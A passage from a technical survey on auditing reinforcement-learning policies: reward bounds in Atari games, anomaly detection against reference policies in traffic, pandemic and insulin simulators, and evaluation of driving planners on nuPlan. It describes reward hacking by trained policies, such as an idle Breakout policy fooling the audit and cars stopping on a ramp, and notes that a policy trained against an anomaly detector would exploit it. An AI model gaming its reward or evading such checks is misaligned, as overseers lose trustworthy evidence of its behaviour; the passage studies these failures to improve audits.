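In Breakout, the player releases a ball and keeps it bouncing against a wall of bricks. Brown and colleagues audited the four saved policies, a policy that never releases the ball, and one trained on the single most probable reward inferred from the 12 demonstrations. That last policy scored 401 points, while the best demonstration scored 32. Auditing it tests how the method rates play far better than any demonstration, although the audit isn't independent because the policy learned from those demonstrations.

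| Policy | True score | Predicted mean | Lower bound | Lower bound after repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.9 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| B | 15.8 | 6.3 | 3.7 | 5.5 |
| C | 27.7 | 10.6 | 5.8 | 12.1 |
| D | 41.2 | 13.9 | 6.2 | 17.1 |
| Trained on inferred reward | 401.0 | 98.2 | −370.2 | 289.1 |
| Never releases the ball | 0 | 41.2 | 1.0 | −13.5 |

The bound of −370.2 is a false alarm about by far the best player. Brown and colleagues' explanation is that none of the demonstrators had reached the top layers of bricks, so the rankings could not rule out a reward that favors hitting only the lower ones. The 401-point policy spends much of its time on screens that no demonstration contains, and its runs last about 8,800 steps, so any penalty for those screens adds up. Outscoring the demonstrators was not enough to cause the false alarm, since policy D also beat the best demonstration and still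 ranked above A, B and C.

The policy that never releases the ball had a bound of 1.0, twice that of policy A, which plays poorly but does play. This counts as a missed fault if the idle policy is compared with A, but not if it is compared with B. The demonstrators presumably all released the ball, so their runs gave no evidence about how much reward a waiting ball should get. Their better runs were probably also longer, which favors rewards that add up over time. As a result, at least 95% of the sampled rewards gave the idle run a positive total. The bound also depends on when the auditor stops the game. Brown and colleagues stopped the idle run at 7,000 steps. If the unchanging screen kept adding reward at the same rate for the 99,994 steps allowed in Beam Rider, the bound would be about 14, higher than policy D's.

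The outcome was worse in Seaquest, where the idle policy's bound was 842.5 and no policy that played had a bound above about 25. The idle policy correctly ranked last in Enduro, a car race, and in Space Invaders. Policies that far outscored the demonstrators ranked first in those two games, though they too had been trained on the inferred reward.

### Repair by ranking the policy's own runs

Brown and colleagues fixed the Breakout audit by adding two runs, one from the 401-point policy, ranked above all 12 demonstrations, and one from the idle policy, ranked below them. When they sampled the rewards again, the 401-point policy's bound moved to 289.1 and the idle policy's to −13.5, and policies A to D stayed in the right order. In Seaquest, adding a single idle clip of 3,000 steps, ranked last, lowered the idle policy's bound from 842.5 to −578.2. It also moved policy D slightly below policy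 B, although D scores slightly more.

The extra computing takes minutes. It is harder to pick out the right policies and know how good their runs are. Brown and colleagues had the game score and had built the idle policy to fool the method. An auditor without a score would have to watch a run and judge it, and the audit was supposed to replace that judgment. After the repair, the low bound on the idle policy mostly reflects the ranking the auditor just added. The new ranking is useful for what it implies about other policies, such as one that releases the ball only after a long wait, but Brown and colleagues did not test any of those.

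The audit figures give some hints about which policies to inspect. The 401-point policy had a high mean but a very low bound, and the idle policy in Breakout had a mean three times policy D's but a bound close to zero. In Seaquest, the idle policy's bound was over 30 times that of any real player, which should prompt anyone to watch the recording. However, a faulty policy with an ordinary mean and bound would not stand out.

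An auditor could also routinely rank some of the policy's own runs, even without suspecting a fault. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, do something similar to fix a faulty proxy reward. They train a policy on the proxy, compare its runs with those of a reference policy, learn a correction to the reward from the comparisons, and train again. One of their test cases is a small grid world where the agent should water tomatoes but can visit a sprinkler that makes every tomato look watered. The policy trained on the proxy heads for the sprinkler, so the judge can see the fault in its runs even if nobody had thought of it.

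In that grid world, the repaired reward led to better policies than the reference policy, which had been trained to water only some of the tomatoes. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues simulated the judge with the true reward because collecting enough judgments from human experts would have been too expensive. Their method also retrains the policy repeatedly, whereas an auditor has one finished policy and might need only a few comparisons. Routine ranking will still miss a fault that doesn't appear in the runs someone watches.

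### A player who only pretends to shoot

One of the authors of Bayesian REX then played some of the games in deliberately different ways. In Beam Rider there were four runs of 1,000 steps each:

| Style of play | Score | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| Plays well | 1,092 | 5.8 |
| Tries but plays badly | 396 | 4.5 |
| Moves and fires but avoids hitting enemies | 176 | 2.4 |
| Never fires and steers into enemy bullets | 0 | 0.8 |

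The method ranked the styles correctly, and run length cannot explain the ranking because the runs are equally long. The run in which the player pretended to shoot looked much like real play, so the features must reflect something about hitting enemies or getting hit. These results come from one person playing each style once. In Enduro, the method also ranked four styles correctly, from good driving down to ramming other cars.

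The results are less reassuring when the human player is compared with the policies. The good human run in Beam Rider scored more than twice as many points as policy A, in fewer steps, but its bound was lower (5.8 against 7.9). In Enduro, the good human run scored 177 and had a bound of −113.2, while a policy that scored 7 had a bound of 48.2. If both sets of figures came from the same sampled rewards, the audit underrated the human player, possibly because the features and the rankings all came from machine play.

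Run length was misleading again in Space Invaders. A player who hid behind a barrier and never fired survived longer and got a bound of 39.0, against 25.9 for one who shot the aliens in two columns and scored 315. When Brown and colleagues judged only the first 600 steps of each run, the three highest-scoring styles took the top three places. But an auditor would have to know that length is misleading in this game to cut the runs, and cutting them would hide any fault that appears later.

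### The same demonstrations with different features

Brown and colleagues say that their bounds are safe only if the features are good, the sampling has covered the plausible rewards, and the rankings are accurate. The rankings were accurate here because they came from the game score, but people who rank runs by eye will get some pairs wrong. Seaquest needed sampling steps ten times as large as the other games did, and an auditor who used the wrong step size could get a bound that looks precise but reflects only a small part of the possible rewards.

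The features may be the most serious concern. In an earlier version of the experiment, Brown and Niekum (2019), in *Deep Bayesian Reward Learning from Preferences*, used the same 12 Breakout demonstrations with features from a network trained only on the rankings. Neither Breakout error appeared, even though the demonstrations had the same gaps. The idle policy got the lowest bound, −134.9, and a policy that scored 420 got the highest, 75.7. But there were new errors in other games. In Enduro, the best policy scored 570 points but got a lower bound than one that scored 8. In Beam Rider, a policy that scored 879 got a bound of 61.2, while one that scored 2,619 got 9.6. Brown and Niekum suspected that the features fitted the rankings too closely. The two versions also differ in how they scale the weights and in some of the policies they judge, so the features may not account for every change.

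Two methods of estimating uncertainty that take less computation did worse. Brown and colleagues trained five separate reward networks and measured how much they disagreed. In Beam Rider and Breakout, this put policy D's bound far below policy A's. They also tried dropout, which switches off random parts of a single network. In Breakout, it gave the idle policy a bound of 3,912, while the policy that scored 401 got a bound of 74. The first method also calls for caution with language models. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) cites a 2022 experiment by Gleave and Irving in which disagreement among several reward models was only weakly related to their errors, partly because all of them had started from the same language model.

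More recent tests mostly use such methods to train policies, but some of the results matter for audits. Bou and colleagues, whose language-model audit also uses frozen features and pairwise comparisons, divided their data into five rounds and updated the inferred reward after each. When they trained a model on the reward from the first round, it avoided toxic words by drifting off topic, repeating itself and breaking off abruptly. The rewards from later rounds reduced toxicity about as much as the true reward did. In a separate comparison, inferring the reward over several rounds gave similar accuracy on the pairs to inferring it in one, but left far less uncertainty about the weights. An auditor therefore cannot tell from accuracy alone whether the rankings determine the reward.

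*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) reports that penalizing unfamiliar answers reduces reward hacking when a language model generates several answers and a reward model picks one. The penalty is based on the errors of a small network trained to predict features of familiar text, because the network makes larger errors on unfamiliar text. The penalty would presumably also count against an unusually good answer, much as the unfamiliar upper bricks counted against the best Breakout player.

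Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026), in *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, infer rewards directly from the pixels of two Atari games, without freezing the features first. Their network estimates the long-term value of each action, with an uncertainty, and calculates the reward from that estimate in one step. They warn that the uncertainty is trained only where there are data, and recommend adding recordings of non-expert play. These recordings need no ranking, because they are there to keep the estimated reward close to the initial assumptions in places the expert never went. An auditor could use the idle policy's own runs for this. The estimated reward for leaving the ball unreleased would then probably be very uncertain, and a person would still have to specify that the policy is supposed to release it.

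## Traffic, pandemic and insulin controllers compared with a reference policy

On the simulated highway and in the Atari games, the auditor had to infer a reward before judging any policy. If people already accept another policy as adequate, the auditor can skip that step and measure how far the new policy departs from the accepted one. This reference policy may be a program trained to copy demonstrations, which then stands in for the demonstrator. Unlike a recorded demonstration, it will produce an action for any situation the auditor puts it in.

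Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, tried this on policies that exploit faulty proxy rewards. In one of their simulators, cars join a highway from a ramp. Most cars follow the Intelligent Driver Model, a standard approximation of human driving in which each car goes as fast as it can and slows down when it gets too close to the car in front. A trained policy sets the acceleration of the few remaining cars. The true reward favors short commutes, and the proxy replaces commute time with average speed, which seems similar.

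Policies with small neural networks learned to merge, which slightly slowed the cars already on the highway. Policies with larger networks stayed stopped on the ramp. This raised the average speed, because far more cars were on the highway than on the ramp, but the people in the stopped cars never arrived. The switch from merging to stopping was sudden. Pan and colleagues tested nine faulty proxies in four simulators, and four of the proxies led to a sudden change like this as the networks grew. An audit that finds no problem in a small network is therefore weak evidence about a larger one trained on the same reward.

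### Comparing choices step by step

Pan and colleagues built a benchmark called Polynomaly to test whether an auditor could detect such policies without access to the true reward. The auditor runs the unknown policy in the simulator and, at regular intervals, gives the reference policy the same input that the unknown policy is receiving. Each policy assigns probabilities to the possible actions, and the auditor measures the distance between the two sets. The unknown policy's actions affect the situations it encounters later, as in a closed-loop test, but the reference policy's outputs have no effect on the run.

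One of the two distances they used is the Hellinger distance, which they define as

H(P, Q) = ½ · Σₐ (√P(a) − √Q(a))²

The Hellinger distance is 0 if the policies assign the same probabilities and 1 if they never choose the same action. The Jensen-Shannon divergence compares each policy's probabilities with the average of the two. In the pandemic simulator, a policy decides each day whether to tighten, keep or loosen social-distancing rules. Suppose the reference policy would keep the rules with probability 0.8, and tighten or loosen them with probability 0.1 each. If the unknown policy would tighten them with probability 0.8, and keep or loosen them with probability 0.1 each, the Hellinger distance for that day is about 0.33.

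The auditor then has to combine a run's distances into one anomaly score. Pan and colleagues tried the mean and the range, which is the gap between the largest and smallest distance. The two scores can rank policies in opposite orders. A policy that differs from the reference by 0.33 on 5 days out of 200 and matches it on the rest has a mean of 0.008 and a range of 0.33. A policy that differs by 0.02 every day has a higher mean but a range of zero.

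Polynomaly has five tasks, four in traffic and one in the pandemic simulator, each with 10 to 23 policies. Pan and colleagues trained networks of different sizes and estimated the true reward of each. One of them then labeled each policy acceptable, problematic or ambiguous by comparing its true reward with that of the others, and they left out the ambiguous ones. This probably makes the benchmark easier than a real audit, which can't leave out borderline cases.

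They scored each detector by its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that it gives a randomly chosen problematic policy a higher anomaly score than a randomly chosen acceptable one. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 100%, and random guessing gives 50%.

| Task | Policies | Problematic | Mean Jensen-Shannon | Mean Hellinger | Range of Hellinger |
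|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merge, goals given the wrong weights | 10 | 7 | 81.0% | 81.0% | 76.2% |
| Merge, speed measured only near the ramp | 16 | 9 | 74.6% | 74.6% | 57.1% |
| Merge, speed in place of commute time | 23 | 7 | 52.7% | 55.4% | 71.4% |
| Bottleneck, goals given the wrong weights | 12 | 9 | 88.9% | 88.9% | 74.1% |
| Pandemic, political cost left out | 13 | 6 | 45.2% | 59.5% | 88.1% |

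The mean Jensen-Shannon distance did best on the bottleneck, where a highway narrows from four lanes to one. It was close to chance on the task with the cars that stop on the ramp and slightly below chance in the pandemic, where the range of Hellinger distances did best. An auditor with no labels would not have known which score to trust. The faulty pandemic policies ignored political cost and tightened the rules before there were clear signs of infection. This may explain why the range did better there, since a few early decisions would barely change the mean but would widen the range noticeably.

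The percentages also rest on very few policies. The bottleneck task has nine problematic policies and three acceptable ones, which makes 27 pairs, so the detector that scored 88.9% ranked 24 of them correctly. Pan and colleagues also report an F-1 score, which combines the share of flagged policies that are problematic with the share of problematic policies that the detector flags. They calculated it at whichever cutoff worked best. On the first merge task, all three detectors scored 0.824, the same score an auditor would get by flagging all ten policies.

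The best pandemic result, an F-1 of 0.923 for the range, still includes a serious false alarm. That score corresponds to flagging all six problematic policies and one acceptable one. Together with the AUROC, it implies that the acceptable policy looked more anomalous than five of the six problematic ones.

### A reference policy outside its experience

The reference policies in Polynomaly were small or medium-sized trained networks. Pan and colleagues chose them because smaller networks had earned reasonable true reward without exploiting the proxy. For the task in which cars stop on the ramp, the reference network had one hidden layer of four units.

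A network that always merges has little or no experience of sitting still on a ramp with a queue behind it. It will still produce probabilities for that situation, as it would for any input, but nothing in its training made them sensible. They may happen to resemble the unknown policy's probabilities, which would hide the fault, or differ from them for no good reason. This could be part of why the mean distances did so badly on that task, though Pan and colleagues did not test the explanation. A human driver who had never stopped on a ramp could still tell the auditor that the right action is to drive on.

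Pan and colleagues also warn that a policy trained to lower its anomaly score would learn to exploit the detector's weaknesses. The score would then no longer be independent evidence, for the same reason that the Beam Rider policy trained on the inferred reward received a better bound than its performance justified.

### Small differences in dose

Comparing actions would have another weakness even if the reference policy's choices were sensible everywhere. Laidlaw and colleagues demonstrate it in a simulator of patients with type 1 diabetes, where a policy decides every five minutes how much insulin to give. Their true reward is a standard measure of the patient's health risk, and their proxy prioritizes low insulin costs. One policy's doses are distributed much like the reference policy's but tend to be slightly smaller, yet the patient's typical glucose levels under it are far outside the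 healthy range. Each of the day's 288 decisions affects the glucose level at which the next one starts, so small differences in dose can add up.

Pan and colleagues had used the same simulator with the roles reversed. Health risk was their proxy, and the true reward was the expected cost to a patient who could not afford much treatment. They priced insulin at $0.32 a unit and an emergency visit at $1,350. Larger networks lowered the risk but used so much insulin that treatment cost more overall. A policy that gives more insulin than the reference is therefore worse under one true reward and may be better under the other. No measure of distance from the reference can show which reward is right.

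Laidlaw and colleagues prove in general that small differences in action can lead to large differences in outcome. Their proof uses a good situation and a bad one that scores higher on the proxy. Once a policy leaves the good situation for the bad one, it cannot return. Suppose nearly every run starts in the good situation, and at each step the reference policy leaves with probability 1% and the audited policy with probability 2%. The squared Hellinger distance between their choices is less than 0.001. But with a discount factor of 0.99, the reference policy spends about half of its time in the bad situation, and the audited policy about two thirds. If the chances of leaving are ten times smaller and the discount factor is 0.999, the squared distance falls about tenfold, but the shares of time stay almost the same.

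From this they conclude that subtracting a penalty for average action distance from the proxy gain cannot guarantee an improvement in the true reward. For any correlation between proxy and true reward below 1, and any scaling of the penalty, there is some environment where the penalized proxy goes up and the true reward goes down. The result covers a large family of distances, including both of those in Polynomaly. It does not cover the range or imply that action distances fail in every environment. For a language model that gives one reply to one prompt, action distance and occupancy distance are the same, because the reply does not affect which prompt comes next.

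### A bound based on where the policy spends its time

The alternative is to compare occupancy measures, which give the share of time each policy spends taking each action in each situation. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that if the proxy reward rises enough relative to the distance between the occupancy measures, the true reward must rise too.

Their result requires a *correlated proxy*, meaning one that has a positive correlation, r, with the true reward across the situations the reference policy encounters and the actions it takes in them. In ordinary traffic, for instance, higher average speeds go with shorter commutes. Their definition of reward hacking applies only to correlated proxies, so it excludes proxies that never tracked the aim, such as a reward for long commutes. The requirement doesn't limit how far the two rewards may diverge outside those situations and actions.

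The correlation between speed and short commutes depends on whose driving the auditor measures. Laidlaw and colleagues found a clear positive correlation when a model of human driving controlled the cars. Pan and colleagues had earlier found a negative one in runs of their own trained networks.

To state the bound, let G be the amount by which the audited policy's average proxy reward exceeds the reference policy's, in standard deviations of the proxy under the reference policy. Let T be the same quantity for the true reward. Then

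T ≥ (1/r) · (G − √((1 − r²) · χ²))

where χ² is the *chi-squared divergence* between the audited policy's occupancy measure μ and the reference policy's, μ_ref:

χ² = Σ μ(s, a)² / μ_ref(s, a) − 1

The proof splits the proxy into a part that tracks the true reward and a leftover part uncorrelated with it. Under the reference policy, the leftover part has variance 1 − r². A policy that spends its time differently can raise the average of the leftover part by at most √((1 − r²)χ²), so any further rise in the proxy must come from the part that tracks the true reward.

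The bound applies only if the reference policy sometimes takes every action that the audited policy takes, because otherwise the sum includes a division by zero. This coverage condition excludes the delivery robot that spent a fifth of its time pushing through queues, since the couriers never pushed through one.

### The stopped cars under the bound

Suppose the reference policy spends 0.1% of its time stopped on the ramp, the audited policy spends 50%, and the two divide the rest of their time in the same proportions. Then χ² is 0.5²/0.001 + 0.5²/0.999 − 1, or about 249, almost all of it from the time stopped on the ramp. At a correlation of 0.9, the limit on the leftover part is √(0.19 × 249), so the proxy must rise by about 6.9 standard deviations before the theorem guarantees any improvement.

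| Correlation under the reference policy | Rise in the proxy needed, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 13.7 |
| 0.9 | 6.9 |
| 0.99 | 2.2 |

If the proxy rose by only 2 standard deviations, the bound at a correlation of 0.9 would be about −5.4. The policy's true reward could then be as much as 5.4 standard deviations below the reference policy's, but this would not show that the policy is bad. The theorem can therefore justify passing a policy but not failing one.

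The example is also sensitive to rare events in the reference data. If the reference policy stopped on the ramp 0.05% of the time instead of 0.1%, χ² would double and the required rise would be 9.7. In a recording of 10,000 moments, that is the difference between five stopped moments and ten. If the recording contained none, the auditor could not tell whether the reference policy stops rarely or never. The bound still applies if it stops rarely, though it is weak, but doesn't apply if it never stops.

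Laidlaw and colleagues proposed the theorem as a guide for training policies. Using it in an audit is a fairly direct inference from their work, since the proof doesn't depend on how the policy was made. They note that one can test whether the bound is above zero. An auditor could estimate G by running both policies, and χ² by using their method of training a second network, called a discriminator, to tell the two policies' behavior apart. If the discriminator is trained perfectly, its output for each situation and action is the logarithm of the ratio between the two policies' shares of time. For the stopped car, that ratio is 500.

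The correlation is harder to get because the auditor doesn't have the true reward. People could score a sample of the reference policy's behavior, and the auditor could fit a reward to those scores. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that if the fitted reward's average squared error is at most 10% of the true reward's variance under the reference policy, the correlation is at least 0.9. The audit would then rely on the scorers as well as the reference policy.

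### Distances as penalties in training

Experiments by Laidlaw and colleagues give indirect evidence about which distance measure an auditor should use. Laidlaw and colleagues trained policies on faulty proxy rewards while penalizing distance from a reference policy, then measured the true reward. If a policy can stay close to the reference under some measure and still earn a low true reward, that measure would also be a poor basis for an audit.

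Each reference policy was a network trained to copy demonstrations, nearly all of them machine-made. The traffic demonstrations came from the Intelligent Driver Model, and the insulin demonstrations came from a conventional controller tuned by the simulator's original designers. The pandemic demonstrations combined hand-written strategies with some that governments had used.

The table gives the median true reward over five training runs, in thousands for traffic and insulin. All values are negative, so closer to zero is better. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is the usual penalty in training language models. It grows with the logarithm of the ratio between the two policies' shares, so it penalizes very unusual behavior much less than the chi-squared divergence does.

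| Policy | Traffic | Pandemic | Insulin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 |
| Proxy, no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 |
| Proxy, action distance (KL) | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 |
| Proxy, action distance (chi-squared) | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 |
| Proxy, occupancy distance (KL) | −1.25 | −11.73 | −48.9 |
| Proxy, occupancy distance (chi-squared) | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 |
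| Trained on the true reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 |

Policies trained without a penalty did far worse than the reference policy in all three simulators. In traffic, every penalty prevented this, and the choice of distance made little difference. But for insulin, penalizing action distance led to policies slightly worse than the reference, while penalizing occupancy distance achieved most of the improvement that came from training on the true reward. The insulin results with action penalties were also sensitive to penalty strength. Halving the chi-squared penalty from 0.001 to 0.0005 lowered the true reward from −94 to −581.

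These results use the best strength of each penalty, which Laidlaw and colleagues chose using the true reward. Nobody would have that reward in practice. They also did not test occupancy distance as a detector on Polynomaly's labeled policies, so it has no AUROC to compare with those of the action distances.

An auditor using any of these distances could flag a good policy by mistake, as the last row of the table shows. In the pandemic simulator, the policy trained on the true reward scored −2.65, while the reference policy scored −12.26. A policy that much better must manage the pandemic very differently, so an auditor who flags large departures from the reference would probably flag it.

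### The worst reward that fits the correlation

The bound has since become tighter. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, consider every possible true reward that has the assumed correlation with the proxy, and train a policy to do well under the worst of them. For a given policy they can calculate that worst case exactly, which leads to a new bound:

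T ≥ r · G − √(1 − r²) · √(χ² − G²)

In the ramp example, this bound gives −5.0 instead of −5.4 when the proxy is up by 2 standard deviations, and 3.7 instead of 3.5 when it is up by 10. Both bounds cross zero when the proxy is up by 6.9 standard deviations, so an auditor who only wants to know whether the policy beats the reference would get the same result from either.

Liu and colleagues also checked whether policies trained by Laidlaw and colleagues' method satisfy the coverage condition. In traffic, such a policy spent about 0.04% of its time on combinations of situation and action that the reference policy never visited, because the discriminator had received too little training to recognize them. More training roughly halved this share, and Liu and colleagues' main method brought it to zero. Even a tiny share can outweigh everything else, because the worst possible reward in unvisited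 situations has no lower limit. Liu and colleagues therefore left the runs containing such situations out of their worst-case figures and reported the share separately. They found no unvisited situations in the pandemic and insulin simulators, but they caution that the discriminator may have missed rare ones.

Liu and colleagues report worst-case figures for 11 combinations of training method and simulator across traffic, pandemic and insulin. All 11 were below zero, so an auditor relying on the bound would not have certified any of the policies, even though ten of them earned a higher true reward than the reference policy. The exception was a pandemic policy trained with Laidlaw and colleagues' method, which scored −12.84 against the reference policy's −12.01. By Laidlaw and colleagues' own definition, this policy was hacking the reward, although their experiments had shown an improvement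 in that simulator.

The result also depends heavily on the correlation the auditor assumes. One finished traffic policy had a worst case of −2,795 at a correlation of 0.1, −268 at 0.3 and −22 at 0.9. Liu and colleagues have no principled way to choose the value and suggest starting with a moderate one. An auditor who assumes too high a correlation may pass a policy that should fail.

As on the highway, limiting the possible rewards makes the audit less pessimistic. In a second version, Liu and colleagues allow only rewards that are weighted sums of known features, with no negative weights. With the proxy's features, the policies trained by this version had worst cases above zero in both traffic (0.20) and the pandemic (0.65). With the true reward's features, both fell below zero, to −0.12 and −0.17. The pandemic proxy had left out political cost, so a bound based only on the proxy's features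 cannot account for it.

The weights in the worst-case reward may be more useful to an auditor than the bound itself, because they show where a policy is most exposed. When political cost was included, it had the largest of the four weights, 0.95, in the worst-case reward for the pandemic policy that did worse than the reference. Liu and colleagues suggest using the weights to find flaws in a proxy. They did not try this for insulin, where choosing among the simulator's many health measures would have required medical knowledge.

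## Rule-based driving planners scored against recordings of human drivers

Programs produced nearly all the demonstrations in the cases so far, but for driving, researchers have long recordings of people. nuPlan is a public collection of 1,282 hours of driving for testing planners, the parts of self-driving cars that choose their path and speed. Karnchanachari, Geromichalos and colleagues, who made the collection, report in *Towards learning-based planning* (2024) that their drivers drove by hand in Las Vegas, Boston, Pittsburgh and Singapore, on routes they knew, with instructions to drive naturally and safely. The recordings are therefore reasonable demonstrations of intended behavior. But the collection leaves out night driving and heavy rain, because other road users are harder to label accurately in those conditions, so auditors can't use it to check whether a planner drives acceptably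 at night.

### Two tests from the same recordings

In nuPlan's open-loop test, the simulator replays a recording of a human driver while the planner repeatedly proposes a path for the next 8 seconds. The score depends on how much each proposed path differs in position and heading from the path the human took.

In the closed-loop test, the planner drives a simulated car for 15 seconds from a recorded starting point. It scores zero for that scenario if it causes a collision with another vehicle, leaves the road or makes almost no progress. Otherwise the score depends mainly on a weighted average of keeping a safe time to collision (weight 5), progress along the route (5), obeying the speed limit (4) and comfort (2), with no credit for staying close to the human's path.

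The closed-loop test has two versions. In the non-reactive version, the other vehicles repeat their recorded movements. In the reactive version, they follow the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), the formula also used for human traffic in the ramp simulations. Pedestrians and cyclists repeat their recorded movements in both.

### A formula from 2000 against learned planners

The IDM can also drive the car under test. The planner searches the map for a sequence of lanes along the route, follows their center line, and sets its acceleration to

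dv/dt = a · (1 − (v/v₀)^δ − (s*/s)²)

where v is the car's speed, v₀ its target speed, s the gap to the vehicle ahead and s* the gap it tries to keep. Engineers choose the acceleration limit a and the exponent δ by hand. Suppose a is 1 m/s², δ is 4, the target speed is 15 m/s and the gap to keep is 20 meters. At 10 m/s on an empty road, the car accelerates at 0.8 m/s². If another car is 40 meters ahead, it accelerates at 0.55 m/s². At 20 meters it brakes gently, at 0.2 m/s², and at 10 meters it brakes at 3.2 m/s².

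Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2023), in *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning*, used this formula to build a stronger rule-based planner called PDM-Closed. The planner cannot change lanes, but it generates 15 plans by combining five target speeds with three positions across its lane. It simulates each plan for 4 seconds, assuming other road users keep their current velocity, and picks the one that scores best on safety, progress and comfort. If even that plan would lead to a collision within 2 seconds, it makes an emergency stop.

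Dauner and colleagues also trained a small neural network, PDM-Open, to predict the human driver's path over the next 8 seconds from the center line and the car's own recent motion, without any information about other road users. They tested these and other planners on 1,118 recorded scenarios, scoring each test from 0 to 100.

| Planner | Open-loop | Closed-loop, replayed traffic | Closed-loop, reactive traffic |
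|---|---|---|---|
| IDM (rules) | 38 | 76 | 77 |
| PDM-Closed (rules) | 42 | 93 | 92 |
| PlanCNN (learned) | 64 | 73 | 72 |
| Urban Driver (learned) | 82 | 53 | 50 |
| PDM-Open (learned) | 86 | 50 | 54 |
| PDM-Hybrid (rules and learned) | 84 | 93 | 92 |
| The human's recorded path | 100 | 94 | 80 |

Used as an audit, the open-loop test would have rejected a good planner and passed a bad one. PDM-Closed drove far better than any purely learned planner, but only the plain IDM resembled the human driver less. PDM-Open drove badly, although it resembled the human most. The test misjudged PDM-Closed even though the recordings were independent evidence about it, since it had not been trained on them. PDM-Open had learned from other recordings in the same collection, so the test was not a proper audit of that planner.

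PDM-Closed's score of 92 is somewhat inflated, because it picks its plans using a formula that closely resembles the benchmark's scoring formula. The plain IDM has no such advantage, and it still beat every purely learned planner in the comparison.

PDM-Hybrid shows that the open-loop score can have little to do with driving. It takes PDM-Closed's plans and uses a neural network to correct only the part more than 2 seconds ahead. The simulator's steering controller uses only the first 2 seconds of a plan before the next one replaces it, so the two planners drive identically. Yet the correction doubled the open-loop score from 42 to 84. Dauner and colleagues suggest comparing only the first 2 seconds of plans when measuring how human-like a planner is.

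### Another acceptable lane

A planner can score badly in the open-loop test because it made a different but equally good choice. In one of Dauner and colleagues' examples, the IDM takes a different lane from the human and stays safely on the road to the end, so it gets a high closed-loop score but a low open-loop score. nuPlan gives a scenario an open-loop score of zero once the error passes a threshold, so a planner that picks the neighboring lane can get the same score as one that drives off the road.

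A recording shows one acceptable action but not how many others there were. Ten drivers at the same junction might choose three different lanes and ten different moments to set off. An auditor could record all ten, but the traffic would be different each time. The auditor could instead replace the single recording with a model of an attentive human driver, as Waymo has done for its robotaxis.

A planner can drive worse after a change that makes it match recordings of human drivers more closely. When Dauner and colleagues cut the IDM's acceleration limit from 1.0 to 0.1 m/s², its open-loop score, which measures that match, rose from 38 to 48, but its score in reactive traffic fell from 77 to 54.

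### Errors that add up

PDM-Open failed because small errors compounded. If a planner steers 2 degrees too far left at 10 m/s, the car moves about 35 centimeters sideways every second. This hardly matters in the open-loop test, because each new plan starts from the position of the recorded car, which is in the middle of its lane. In the closed-loop test, the car starts each new plan where the last one left it, so after 5 seconds it is 1.7 meters off center, far enough to cross the line in most lanes.

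Worse, the planner is now in a situation that rarely appears in its training recordings, because the human drivers stayed in their lanes and seldom had to steer back from the edge. An auditor with the same recordings also has few examples of it. In an example from Dauner and colleagues, PDM-Open begins to extrapolate its own errors after half a second and eventually drives off the road. This is the mechanism behind the εH² growth in loss that Rajaraman and colleagues describe.

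Another of Dauner and colleagues' experiments fits this explanation. They trained a version of PDM-Open without the center line, first giving it only the car's current motion and then adding the previous 2 seconds. This raised the open-loop score from 69 to 72 but lowered the score in reactive traffic from 51 to 38. A human's last 2 seconds of driving are a good guide to what that human does next, so a network can score well against recordings by continuing the car's recent motion, but when the network is driving, it continues its own mistakes.

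### Simulated traffic that behaves unlike people

Closed-loop scores can be misleading too. The human's recorded path scored 94 when the other vehicles repeated their recorded movements, but only 80 when they followed the IDM. The first score falls short of 100 partly because the steering controller sometimes drifts off the path it is given. The second is 14 points lower because the simulated vehicles no longer do what the human was responding to, and a replayed path cannot adjust to them. PDM-Closed's higher reactive score of 92 therefore doesn't show that it drives better than people do.

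In *nuPlan-R*, Peng, Yao and colleagues (2025) replaced the IDM vehicles with vehicles controlled by a model trained on recorded traffic. IDM vehicles react only to the vehicle ahead and never leave their lane, while the learned vehicles also change lanes, cut in and give way at junctions. The learned vehicles' times to collision also matched the recorded distribution much more closely. Peng and colleagues then tested the same planners in both kinds of traffic, on randomly chosen scenes and on a set of hard ones.

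| Planner | Random scenes, IDM traffic | Random scenes, learned traffic | Hard scenes, IDM traffic | Hard scenes, learned traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The human's recorded path | 75.9 | 94.3 | 68.8 | 85.9 |
| IDM (rules) | 72.4 | 70.8 | 62.3 | 57.5 |
| PDM-Closed (rules) | 91.6 | 90.6 | 75.2 | 67.3 |
| RasterModel (learned) | 68.6 | 66.3 | 52.4 | 51.1 |
| PlanTF (learned) | 78.9 | 85.0 | 60.3 | 73.4 |
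| Diffusion Planner (learned) | 83.2 | 88.5 | 68.8 | 75.7 |

The human's path gained 18 points on the random scenes, so most of its apparent weakness came from the IDM traffic. PDM-Closed lost only 1 point on those scenes and still outscored every purely learned planner, but on the hard scenes it lost 8 points and fell behind two learned planners it had beaten. Dauner and colleagues' finding therefore holds for ordinary driving, but in difficult situations the auditor's choice of traffic model can change which planner scores highest.

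The learned traffic isn't neutral either. Only the vehicles that interact most with the car under test react to it. The rest repeat their recorded movements, which probably favors the human's recorded path. The traffic model and the learned planners were also trained on human driving, so the planners may do better partly because they drive like the vehicles around them.

### Safety rules applied to short plans

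An auditor can avoid simulating reactions altogether by checking short plans against rules. *NAVSIM* (2024) presents a benchmark, also called NAVSIM, in which a planner looks at a real scene once and commits to a path for 4 seconds. The simulator moves the car along that path while everyone else repeats their recorded movements. It then scores the outcome as

score = NC × DAC × (5·TTC + 5·EP + 2·C) / 12

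NC is 1 if the car causes no collision, and DAC is 1 if it stays on the drivable surface. Hitting a road user or leaving that surface makes the score zero. TTC is 1 if the car keeps a safe time to collision, EP is the car's progress as a share of what PDM-Closed could safely achieve, and C measures comfort. Choosing a different lane from the human driver does not lower the score unless it leads to one of these faults.

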